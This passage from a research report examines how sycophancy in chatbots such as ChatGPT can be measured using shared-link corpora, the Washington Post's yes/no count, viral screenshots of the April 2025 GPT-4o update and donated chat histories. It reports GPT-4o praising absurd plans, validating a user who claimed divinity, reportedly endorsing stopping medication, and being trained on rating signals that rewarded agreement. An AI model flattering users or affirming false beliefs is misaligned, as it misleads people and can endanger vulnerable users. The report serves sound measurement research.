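|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 71.9% | 5.28 | May 2023 – Aug 2025 |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 12.1% | 1.41 | Apr 2023 – Oct 2025 |
| Grok | 14,415 | 10.1% | 3.69 | Dec 2024 – Oct 2025 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 5.2% | 4.92 | Apr 2024 – Sep 2025 |
| Claude | 946 | 0.7% | 4.49 | Not recorded |

An overall sycophancy rate for ShareChat would mostly reflect ChatGPT, which supplied 72% of the conversations and 82% of the exchanges. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, makes up 12% of the conversations but less than 4% of the exchanges, so its effect on the overall rate depends on whether the rate is calculated per conversation or per exchange. Yan and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from people's sharing habits and how much from their own sampling. They also warn that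 comparisons between platforms mix differences between the products with differences between the periods covered.

The subjects vary by platform too. Requests for information made up 63.3% of user messages to Perplexity and 34.2% of those to ChatGPT. A language model classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human coders on 82 of 100 English messages. Nobody tested it on the other languages, although English accounts for only 61.8% of the conversations.

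The 17,305 Perplexity conversations in ShareChat came from 4,763 people, an average of 3.6 each. ShareChat has no user identifiers for the other platforms, so the number of people who contributed those conversations is unknown.

ShareChat has a clear advantage over WildChat because its replies come from the companies' own websites and apps, with their hidden instructions and safety layers in place. Klem and Peters found that these can change a model's sycophancy considerably. But the data fields that Yan and colleagues extracted don't include the chatbot's memory of the user or any standing instructions the user had given it. If a user's standing instructions told ChatGPT to be relentlessly encouraging, its praise would look spontaneous in the dataset.

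ShareChat's conversations are also longer than WildChat's, averaging 4.62 exchanges against 1.61 in the current WildChat release. Automated requests lower the WildChat average, but they can't explain the whole gap. Even if the 39% of conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson classed as templated had one exchange each, the rest would average only 2.0. The extra length alone would give ShareChat a higher sycophancy rate per conversation.

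ShareChat conversations vary widely around their average length. Half have no more than two exchanges, while a few run to hundreds. A sycophancy rate calculated per reply would give each of those long conversations far more weight than a typical one.

### Does sharing afterwards avoid the observer effect?

Yan and colleagues argue that ShareChat avoids the observer effect because its users shared their conversations only after having them. The observer effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know that researchers will read their words.

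Users of shared links can still make a good impression by choosing which conversations to publish. A person who would have avoided mentioning a divorce on WildChat can discuss it freely with ChatGPT and then keep that conversation private. The subject is then missing from both collections, even though the wording of the published conversations is more natural. Yan and colleagues accept much of this, writing that sharing afterwards replaces the observer effect with self-selection and that neither kind of corpus shows the true distribution.

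The ShareChat paper treats the dataset's low level of toxic content as a sign of self-selection. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05% in WildChat, which suggests that people hold back conversations they would be embarrassed to show. However, the figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M was 3.08%, almost the same as ShareChat's, even though its users had agreed to publication in advance. WildChat may have attracted more people who wanted to write explicit material anonymously. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sharing. It also doesn't support the idea that WildChat's users were on their best behaviour.

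Users who share a conversation afterwards may still have planned to post it from the start. For example, a user might make a ridiculous claim to see whether the chatbot will praise it, and share the conversation only if it does. Both the prompt and the decision to publish would then raise the measured rate of sycophancy.

Yan and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of data together to get a fuller picture. This would work well for sycophancy if one collection gave too high a rate and the other too low a rate, because the true rate would lie between them. But if both contain too few conversations about private troubles, both rates may be too low, even if they agree closely.

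### The Washington Post's count of "yes" and "no"

In November 2025 The Washington Post published an analysis of 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. The Post had downloaded the conversations, which dated from June 2024 to August 2025, from the Internet Archive, according to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reported that the Post found about 17,500 replies in which ChatGPT began by affirming what the user had written, using words such as "yes" or "correct". This was about ten times the number that began with words such as "no" or "wrong".

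Most of ChatGPT's replies in the Post's conversations probably began with neither agreement nor disagreement. If those conversations were as long as the ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat, which came from the same archive, they contained about 248,000 replies. Around 7% would then have opened with agreement and 0.7% with disagreement, so the ten-to-one ratio would describe only about 8% of the replies.

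The ratio isn't a sycophancy rate, because many questions deserve a "yes". People often ask a chatbot to confirm something they already have good reason to believe, such as whether they have understood a rule correctly. Suppose that every reply in the count answers a yes-or-no question, and that ChatGPT never gives a wrong "no". Let q be the share of questions for which "yes" is the right answer, and s the share of the remaining questions to which ChatGPT wrongly answers "yes". Then

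ratio of yes to no = (q + (1 − q)s) / ((1 − q)(1 − s))

A ratio of ten is compatible with very different values of s:

| Questions that deserve a "yes" (q) | Wrong "yes" when "no" was right (s) | Share of all "yes" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 45% |
| 80% | 55% | 12% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 91% | 0% | 0% |

If users were right half the time, a ratio of ten would mean that ChatGPT agreed with most of their mistakes. If they were right ten times out of eleven, a perfectly accurate chatbot would produce the same ratio. To distinguish these cases, someone has to check whether the users were right.

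The opening word is also a poor indicator of whether a reply is sycophantic. "Yes" may introduce a serious objection, or simply mean that ChatGPT will do what the user asked. A reply can also be highly sycophantic without opening with "yes". In one of the Post's examples, a user looked for links between Google's parent company, the film *Monsters, Inc.* and a plan for global domination. ChatGPT's answer, as Gizmodo quotes it, begins "Let's line up the pieces" and goes on to call the film a disclosure of the "corporate New World Order". A search for "yes" and "correct" would miss this reply, although it is much worse than many the search would find.

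Sharing and archiving can change the ratio of "yes" to "no" replies. If replies that open with "yes" are r times as likely to reach the archive as those that open with "no", the observed ratio is r times the true one. If r were 2, an observed ratio of ten would mean a true ratio of five. This might happen if people shared conversations to show a friend that even ChatGPT agreed with them. If they preferred to share surprising corrections, the true ratio would be higher than ten. We can't tell from the count alone which is the case. Long conversations also affect the count, because someone who spends a hundred messages building a theory with ChatGPT can add dozens of affirmations.

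The Post classified about 10% of the conversations in its archive as involving users' emotions, whereas OpenAI had reported that fewer than 3% of messages did. People may be more likely to share emotional conversations, but the gap could also arise because one figure counts conversations and the other counts messages. If 3% of messages were emotional, scattered at random, and every conversation had 5.28 user messages, about 15% of conversations would contain at least one emotional message (1 − 0.97^5.28). Emotional messages cluster and conversations vary in length, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be near 10% without any selection. Gizmodo also mentions differences in method and self-selection as possible explanations.

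### How often users questioned the answers

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) applied the same labels to ShareChat and WildChat. They examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. If the reply contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it, a language model labelled the user's message as accepting, checking or challenging. Asking for a source counted as checking, and saying the chatbot was wrong counted as challenging, whether or not the user was right.

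Users checked or challenged 30.3% of the qualifying replies in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. This could mean that people like to share arguments with chatbots. However, the two samples differ in many other respects:

| | ShareChat sample | WildChat sample |
|---|---|---|
| Products | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity apps | Research chatbot using OpenAI models |
| Geography | No restriction by country | United States only |
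| End of period | October 2025 | July 2025 |
| Conversations | 44,847 | 53,160 |
| Average pairs per conversation | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Pairs that qualified | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| Qualifying replies checked or challenged | 30.3% | 25.2% |

The choice of model alone could account for the gap between the two collections. Within WildChat, users checked or challenged 20.1% of replies from an early 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.8% of those from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. That difference is almost three times as large as the gap. Within ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations, the rate was 37.6% for models known to use step-by-step reasoning and 32.5% for others. Neither comparison shows that the model caused the difference, because newer models also had different users and tasks. But a sample with more conversations from older models could easily have a lower rate for reasons unrelated to sharing.

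Subject matter also differs. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five qualifying pairs and selected the tenth in which users questioned the chatbot most. These made up 14.0% of conversations about technical help but 5.2% of those about writing. WildChat contains a lot of writing and fiction, which would lower its overall rate of such conversations.

A fairer comparison would match conversations by ChatGPT model, subject and length. Matching by country would be harder, because ShareChat doesn't record where its users live. Researchers could instead include WildChat users from outside the United States, although the two sets of English-speaking users might still come from different countries.

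A human coder who audited the model's labels agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. The audit didn't measure how many such messages the model missed, so the model may have missed more in one collection than in the other.

The figures also show how often a chatbot had the chance to give in to an objection. ShareChat users checked or challenged about 1.7 replies per conversation in this sample, compared with about 0.6 in WildChat, mainly because ShareChat conversations were longer. The difference per reply was much smaller. If models gave in equally often when challenged, far more ShareChat conversations would include a case of it. But a low rate of challenges can't be taken as a sign of candour, because a chatbot that confirms everything its users believe gives them little reason to object.

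### Striking flattery and private advice

Users' choices about what to share can bias a sycophancy estimate in either direction. Some users publish absurd or extravagant flattery because it is entertaining, or to complain or warn others, which raises the estimate. But people may keep conversations about their relationships to themselves, which would lower it, since Anthropic found more sycophancy in relationship advice than in other personal guidance.

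The evidence for the first pressure is thin. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) used 73 keywords to find discussions of sycophancy on Reddit between July and December 2025. The posts show that some users notice flattery and discuss it publicly, but the study can't measure how much more likely a flattering conversation is to be shared, because it has no record of the conversations people didn't mention. It also misses users who shared a flattering reply because they believed it.

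Users probably keep most intimate conversations private, but they clearly share some. Mollaeefar and colleagues found private data in 8% of the shared conversations they analysed, most often users' locations and identities. Health made up less than 4% of the privacy problems they detected. They argue that conversations never meant for others probably contain more private data, so 8% is a lower bound for chatbot use in general. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no unshared conversations to test it on.

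Other reports suggest that a good deal of intimate material becomes public. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes people using ChatGPT to understand their relationships. The Post concluded, as Slashdot quotes it, that users were "overwhelmingly turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship". Some people post such material deliberately. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) drew on dialogues with companion chatbots that Reddit users had shared as screenshots. People who are generally reluctant to publish advice may still send a link to someone they trust, such as a sister, to settle a family quarrel, and that link may also end up in an archive.

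The table shows how different sharing habits would change the measured rate of sycophancy in the earlier example, where advice is a tenth of the traffic and the true rates are 45% for advice, 5% for everything else and 9% overall. The columns show how much more likely people are to share a sycophantic conversation than a non-sycophantic one on the same subject.

| Chance of sharing advice, compared with other subjects | Flattery makes no difference | Twice as likely | Five times as likely |
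|---|---|---|---|
| Never shared | 5.0% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| One third as likely | 6.4% | 12.1% | 25.6% |
| Equally likely | 9.0% | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Three times as likely | 15.0% | 26.1% | 46.9% |

Even if nobody shared advice, the measured rate would fall only to 5%, because other conversations are sometimes sycophantic too. A preference for sharing flattery could raise the rate without a similar limit, and a modest preference could make up for the missing advice. If people were a third as likely to share advice as other subjects, but 1.4 times as likely to share a sycophantic conversation as another on the same subject, the measured rate would return to 9%, though too little of the sycophancy would come from advice.

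By these calculations, an overestimate is somewhat more likely than an underestimate if people tend to share flattering replies. But they may not. Users may be embarrassed by gushing replies, or may mostly share useful answers regardless of tone, as the mix of tasks in ShareGPT suggests. In that case, the shortage of advice conversations would have the larger effect, and the measured rate would be too low. Reporting separate rates for advice and other subjects would remove the effect of topic, but not the effect of people choosing flattering replies within each topic.

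The Perplexity conversations in ShareChat allow a partial test of that second effect. The dataset records how often people viewed and shared many of them, so a researcher could check whether the more popular ones are more sycophantic. The result might not apply to ChatGPT, because Perplexity's users mostly look up facts. Only 1.2% of their messages fall under self-expression, the category that includes relationships and personal reflection.

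Account exports would allow a better test. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 300 people, and the files included a list of the conversations each person had shared. Researchers could label shared and unshared conversations from the same accounts, then calculate how much more likely people were to share the sycophantic ones. Even if people had shared only one in 200 of the 138,231 conversations collected, there would be about 700 shared ones to compare. This would measure the selection that happens when users create a link, but not when the archive saves the page or a researcher retrieves it.

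## Screenshots of GPT-4o in April 2025: what viral examples can show

In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it praise almost anything users wrote. Users posted screenshots of the replies on X and Reddit, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The screenshots pointed to a real fault that the company's tests had missed. They can't show how common sycophancy was, because nobody knows how many similar replies users didn't post.

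### The update and the rollback

Some users already found GPT-4o too eager to please after an update on 27 March, Crouse reported on 22 April in *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* (2025). OpenAI began releasing the next version on Thursday 24 April and finished the following day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). That Friday, someone on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to fix it (The Star, *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why*, 2025).

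Many of the screenshots were funny. Willison quotes a Reddit example in which GPT-4o called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when another user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other examples were more worrying. *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* (Del Valle, The Verge) describes a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. GPT-4o replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

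On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that the "last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that late March version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding.

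### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the release

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update's training had used a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

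Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

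Accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the staff's doubts.

The A/B tests failed mainly because of what OpenAI measured. It looked at ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and people may rate a reply highly because it flatters them. Testing on a random sample of users would have had the same problem.

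Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Fortune, guessed that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two replies side by side but get irritated when every reply flatters them. This may explain some of the complaints. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return to the new version daily, so many people may not have tired of it. The users who posted complaints may have disliked the flattery much more than the average user did.

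### What a screenshot leaves out

A genuine screenshot proves that the model can produce a certain reply. It doesn't show how often the same prompt would get that reply, or what else influenced it.

Like the conversations in ShareChat, a screenshot usually doesn't show the user's custom instructions or ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. OpenAI found that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

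Earlier messages can matter too. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* describes a user who tried to point out the model's sycophancy to it and received more compliments. Someone who saw only the last reply might not realise that the conversation was about flattery. A public link to the whole conversation would show this.

Users can also regenerate a reply until they get one worth posting. If a prompt produces absurd praise 5% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^20). The screenshot looks the same as one from a first attempt. People can also edit an image, or change the text on a web page before capturing it.

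Screenshots are hard to check. In one widely reported example, GPT-4o apparently praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals. Del Valle reported that an editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured reply. The image may have been fake, but the original user may also have had different settings or earlier messages, or the editor may have tried the prompt after OpenAI changed the system prompt. Chance could also explain the difference. Even if a prompt produced dangerous praise 95% of the time, one attempt in twenty would give a measured reply. To show with 95% confidence that the prompt produced dangerous praise less than 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 measured replies in a row.

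Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI declined to comment on the case. The two articles quote different words but may describe the same conversation, so anyone counting examples in the press could count it twice.

The Star reported that some users deliberately made their prompts sound unintelligent. Such prompts are good tests because almost anyone can see that the praise is undeserved, but they provide little evidence of how often ChatGPT flattered people who asked ordinary questions.

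### Why the number of posts does not give a rate

The number of sycophantic conversations that users post depends on three quantities:

posts = conversations × sycophancy rate × chance of posting

The chance of posting here means the chance that a user posts a conversation that was sycophantic. Around the time of the update, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI. Suppose each had one conversation a week and 50 of them posted a sycophantic one. Very different sycophancy rates could produce those 50 posts:

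| Sycophancy rate | Sycophantic conversations | Chance of posting one | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.01% | 50 |
| 1 in 10 | 50 million | 0.0001% | 50 |

We can calculate only the product of the two unknowns from the count, and it is one in ten million. Users can't post more sycophantic conversations than they have, so if the posts are genuine and come from different conversations, the sycophancy rate must be at least that high, but this minimum is too low to be useful.

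We also can't estimate how common sycophancy was from the share of screenshots that show it. Few people post an ordinary, balanced answer, so sycophantic replies could make up nearly all the ChatGPT screenshots people share even if they were rare in use. The selection ratio r is so large that the observed rate is close to 100% for almost any true rate.

The count also cannot show how sycophancy changes over time, because news coverage affects how likely users are to post. If publicity made users ten times as likely to post a sycophantic conversation, the number of posts in the second row of the table would rise from 50 to 500 with no change in the model. If OpenAI halved the sycophancy rate in the same week, there would still be 250 posts, five times as many as before.

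The FDA, the US drug regulator, similarly warns that voluntary reports of side effects can't be used to calculate how often they happen, because publicity and other factors influence whether people report them. People are also more likely to report serious and unexpected events than minor ones, according to the guide to VAERS, the US government's system for reports of problems after vaccination. Chatbot users likewise probably post absurd praise more often than quiet agreement with a mistaken belief, even if the agreement does more harm.

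Publicity can also change how people use the chatbot. Once the first screenshots spread, some users probably tried ridiculous ideas on ChatGPT to see what would happen. This would increase both the number of sycophantic conversations and the chance that users post them, even if the model answered ordinary questions the same way as before.

The popularity of a post is an even weaker guide to how many people received similar replies, because likes measure how many people enjoyed the post. Know Your Meme lists posts from 27 April that received between 7,000 and 21,000 likes in a day, and the most popular was a meme based on the film *I, Robot*.

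A fall in posts is just as hard to interpret. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about uses such as programming became less common while ChatGPT's audience grew. The researchers suggest that these uses became routine, or that people moved to more specialised forums. Users might also stop posting about flattery because they have got used to it.

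Users also post about some subjects far more than others. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints that Dai and colleagues identified involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI's researchers had put such use at about 2% of messages. People who felt attached to GPT-4o had a particular reason to complain when they lost it, so the gap doesn't measure a general tendency to post emotional conversations.

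The faulty version was available for about four days, so even an accurate sycophancy rate for that period would be little evidence of the rate during the rest of the year. If the faulty version had raised the rate from 9% to 40% for those four days, the average for the year would have risen only to 9.3%.

### What the public examples caught

Public examples are better for finding a fault than for measuring how common it is. Hundreds of millions of people try far more prompts than a company's testers can, and a few genuine examples are enough to trigger an investigation. Only the company can then check its logs to see how often the problem occurs.

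OpenAI confirmed that the April 2025 update had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, as the viral examples had suggested, and thanked the people who had spoken up. Besides the posts, the company had evidence from usage and internal signals, which it monitored over the weekend. Neither of its accounts of the episode gives a sycophancy rate before or after the update, so they confirm the direction of the change but not its size.

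An earlier warning also came from people who chose to report their experiences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

Dai and colleagues tested whether Reddit posts could have given a systematic warning. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The team built a method that raises an alert when a topic grows significantly, and applied it to the old posts in chronological order. It would have flagged the growth in therapy posts as early as 29 October 2024, six months before the faulty update.

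This is evidence that public posts can reveal a change in how people use a chatbot, but the test was easier than real monitoring. The researchers chose to track therapy knowing that it had turned out to be important. The method also gave no alert when it relied on topic categories built from the earliest posts. Therapy posts are not reports of sycophancy, but OpenAI could have learned from them that more people were bringing its chatbot problems on which flattery can do harm.

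### What Reddit users complained about

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined complaints from the same Reddit forum after the April episode. The dataset contains 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users, all from July to December 2025.

Many users noticed praise at the start of a reply, such as being told they had asked a beautiful question. Others ran their own tests. One gave ChatGPT weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Some gave Claude or Gemini the same prompt and got more criticism, and others saw ChatGPT reverse its answer when they worded a question differently. However, some users valued the validation during mental health crises or after trauma.

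By counting words from prepared lists, the researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. They warn that these figures are not true prevalence rates. The search terms included broad words such as "conversation", "political" and "letter", which probably brought in many unrelated discussions. If half the discussions were unrelated, 19% of the relevant ones would express serious concern, but neither percentage would measure how often ChatGPT was sycophantic.

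The complaints are also unreliable evidence of when sycophancy rose or fell. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, which conflicts with OpenAI's account unless the user meant the version restored after the rollback. Another believed ChatGPT's praise for a project and lost confidence only after other people began to discuss the chatbot's flattery. Publicity changed what that user recognised as sycophancy, perhaps long after the conversations took place. Complaints also continued after the release of GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating than GPT-4o.

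Researchers can still use the complaints to decide what to look for. Opening praise is easy to find with a keyword search, but a classifier that looks only for praise would miss a chatbot that changes its answer to suit the wording of a question. To detect that, researchers could ask the same question in different wordings and compare the replies. They would still need a sample of ordinary conversations to learn how often users ask questions that invite this behaviour.

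## Whole ChatGPT histories donated by paid volunteers

Researchers can also ask people for a copy of their entire ChatGPT history. This method is called data donation, although researchers usually pay the donors. Donors hand over everything, so they don't pick out funny or impressive conversations, and they wrote most of it before they heard of the study. Selection mainly affects who donates, because donors have to see the advertisement, meet the entry requirements and be willing to give strangers years of private messages.

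### From recruitment to upload

The method grew out of European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for using this right in research. Researchers recruit participants, who request their data and save it on their own devices. Software on the device extracts what the study needs, and each participant then decides whether to send it.

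Studies of ChatGPT follow roughly the same steps but collect the conversation text, because researchers can't recognise flattery from message length and timing. They usually recruit on sites such as Prolific and Clickworker, where people complete surveys and small tasks for money. Screening questions remove people who rarely use ChatGPT. Those who qualify request an export of their chat history from OpenAI, download it and upload it to the researchers. Software removes names and contact details, either on the participant's computer or after the upload.

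Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) give counts for most of these steps in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They recruited Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada who had already said they used ChatGPT.

| Step | People remaining | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Answered both screening questions | 4,600 | – |
| Used ChatGPT at least once a week | 2,985 | 65% |
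| Had also had an account for at least a month | 2,884 | 97% |
| Completed the study and donated their ChatGPT history | 767 | 27% |
| Later donated their Prolific records as well | 425 | 55% |

The largest loss came between qualifying and donating. The counts don't separate people who refused from people who gave up along the way, but research on other platforms, reviewed in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that giving up is common. In one study, by Keusch and colleagues, about 80% of more than 900 German Facebook users said they were willing to donate, but only a third of those managed to. Donors made up about 27% of the whole group, the same share as in the table, and most of the loss came after people had said they were willing.

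Donors may also have deleted conversations from their accounts, either years earlier or just before requesting the export. In the running example, where advice accounts for half of the sycophantic conversations, deleting a quarter of the advice conversations and nothing else would lower the measured rate from 9% to 8.1%. Deleting half of them would lower it to 7.1%.

Zhao, Magu and colleagues recommend letting donors choose which kinds of data and which periods they share. This protects donors and the people they wrote about, but it brings back some of the selection that a full export avoids.

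### InVivoGPT

Karnam, Dash and colleagues built one of the most detailed collections, InVivoGPT, for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they collected the histories of 300 Prolific users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Men made up 61% of the group, only four people were 65 or older, and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus.

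Participants received $2 for completing a survey and $5 for their conversations, the only files they had to provide. They could earn another $3 for files such as images and PDFs, $1 for the list of conversations they had shared, and $1 for the record of replies they had rated. Researchers could use the ratings to test whether people approved more of flattering replies, but only for donors who chose to include their ratings.

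The collection has 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns, each a prompt and a reply. Karnam and colleagues compared it first with all of WildChat and then with 300 of the 837 WildChat users who met the same activity rule.

| Average | InVivoGPT | WildChat, all users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 461 | 1.8 | 418 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
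| Duration of a conversation | 16.6 hours | 0.2 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Period of activity | 714 days | 2.2 days | 333 days |

WildChat's heavy users had almost as many conversations as the donors, but their conversations were much shorter, so heavy use alone doesn't explain the donors' longer conversations. The durations suggest that donors often came back to an old conversation hours or days later. Automated requests probably also lower WildChat's averages.

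If 1% of replies were sycophantic, as in the earlier example, 5.9% of conversations of InVivoGPT's average length would contain a sycophantic reply, but only 1.7% of conversations of WildChat's average length would. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations averaged 5.28 exchanges, much closer to InVivoGPT's average than to WildChat's, so people who publish links don't seem to favour unusually long conversations on average.

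Donated histories also contain more private material. GPT-4o flagged personal data in 35% of InVivoGPT conversations, while Mollaeefar and colleagues found private data in 8% of shared ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because InVivoGPT used European law's broad definition of personal data, but the gap is consistent with people choosing not to share links to private conversations.

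### How the activity rule selects

A minimum of 100 conversations excludes many people who use ChatGPT regularly. Among the donors whom Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues recontacted, the median donor had about one conversation every four days. At that pace, it takes about 13 months to reach 100. The rule so favours older accounts as well as heavier users, and older accounts include more conversations with models that OpenAI has since replaced.

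The eligibility requirement may also favour people who like flattery. Someone who found ChatGPT's praise irritating and left after a month can't qualify. In OpenAI's A/B tests of April 2025, users were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version, which suggests that flattery can keep people active.

The activity rule may have only a modest effect on the average rate. Suppose half of all users receive sycophantic replies in 12% of their conversations and the other half in 6%, so the true average is 9%. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second met the rule, the average among qualified users would be 9.6%.

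The rule matters far more for the share of users who have ever had a sycophantic conversation. If each conversation independently has a 9% chance of being sycophantic, about 76% of people with 15 conversations have had at least one, compared with over 99.9% of people with 100. InVivoGPT would give a figure close to 100% for almost any plausible rate of sycophancy.

Researchers can average the per-person rates so that heavy users don't dominate, but the precision then depends on the number of people. If individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average for 300 people has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Treating the 138,231 conversations as independent would give a misleading margin of 0.15 points.

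### Histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes a larger collection with no comparable minimum. It contains 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited active ChatGPT users through Clickworker between December 2025 and February 2026 and based the pay on local minimum wages. The median donor had 60 conversations, and the median was below 100 in all four countries, so most donors would not have met InVivoGPT's activity rule.

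*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports 1,242,109 user messages in the same donations, or about 6.1 per conversation, which is close to the average in InVivoGPT. Because the two projects found similar lengths despite using different recruitment sites, countries and entry rules, six turns is probably a better guide to ordinary ChatGPT use than WildChat's 1.7.

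The donors aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. Two thirds were men, although most of the Brazilian donors were women, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Many were students, and all did paid work online. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think this probably reduced the share of office work in the data and increased the number of conversations about making money online.

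Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country. By the end of the period, the classifier labelled about a fifth of conversations as "expressing", meaning the user shared feelings or personal circumstances. Only 35% of these labels were correct, so the true share could be much lower. Conversations with this label were also less likely to be in the country's dominant language, so a study that labels sycophancy only in that language would miss some of the conversations where people are most likely to want reassurance.

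The exports include the entries ChatGPT saved to its memory of each user, which neither WildChat nor ShareChat records. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found 7,051 of these entries, and in fewer than 5% of cases had the user apparently asked ChatGPT to remember something. Memory profiles made several models more sycophantic in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Researchers could look for the same effect here by using the entries to compare a person's conversations before and after ChatGPT began saving information, though they would have to account for changes in the model over the same period.

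The collection in the same paper also shrank after donation. Zaman and Hoque say they dropped people with ten or fewer messages, and kept 1,057 users and 179,057 conversations. The 195 people they dropped could have written at most 1,950 messages in total, yet 23,533 conversations disappeared. Another step must have removed most of them, and its effect on a sycophancy rate would depend on which conversations it removed.

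Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed a much smaller collection in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. The collection contains 10,536 messages from 36 students at an American university. The researchers recruited the students with campus flyers and paid them up to $20, according to *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026).

### Who agrees to donate

In the German Facebook study, trust in researchers predicted both willingness to donate and completion of the donation. Other predictors vary between platforms. Zhao, Magu and colleagues cite a comparison of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok by Wedel and colleagues, in which TikTok users were the least likely to complete a donation. Findings about Facebook may therefore not apply to ChatGPT, whose histories can contain health worries and drafts of difficult messages.

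Skatova and Goulding found that a belief in collective benefit and a sense of social duty were the strongest predictors of intending to donate data, while self-serving motives made people less likely to intend to donate. Chen and Pino (2026) cite this result in *Me Among Us*, which tested whether the way a request is presented changes real decisions. They asked 24 graduate students to donate their calendars. Seven of the eight students who saw their own data compared with other students' agreed, but only three of the eight who saw everyone's data combined did. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

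Paid recruitment may attract different people than an appeal to public benefit, and it can also change what the histories contain. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed. The workers had used ChatGPT to help with answers in 7,100 submissions, about 17 per worker. The average donor in what appears to be the original collection had 244 conversations. If each of these submissions used one conversation, they would make up about 7% of the histories.

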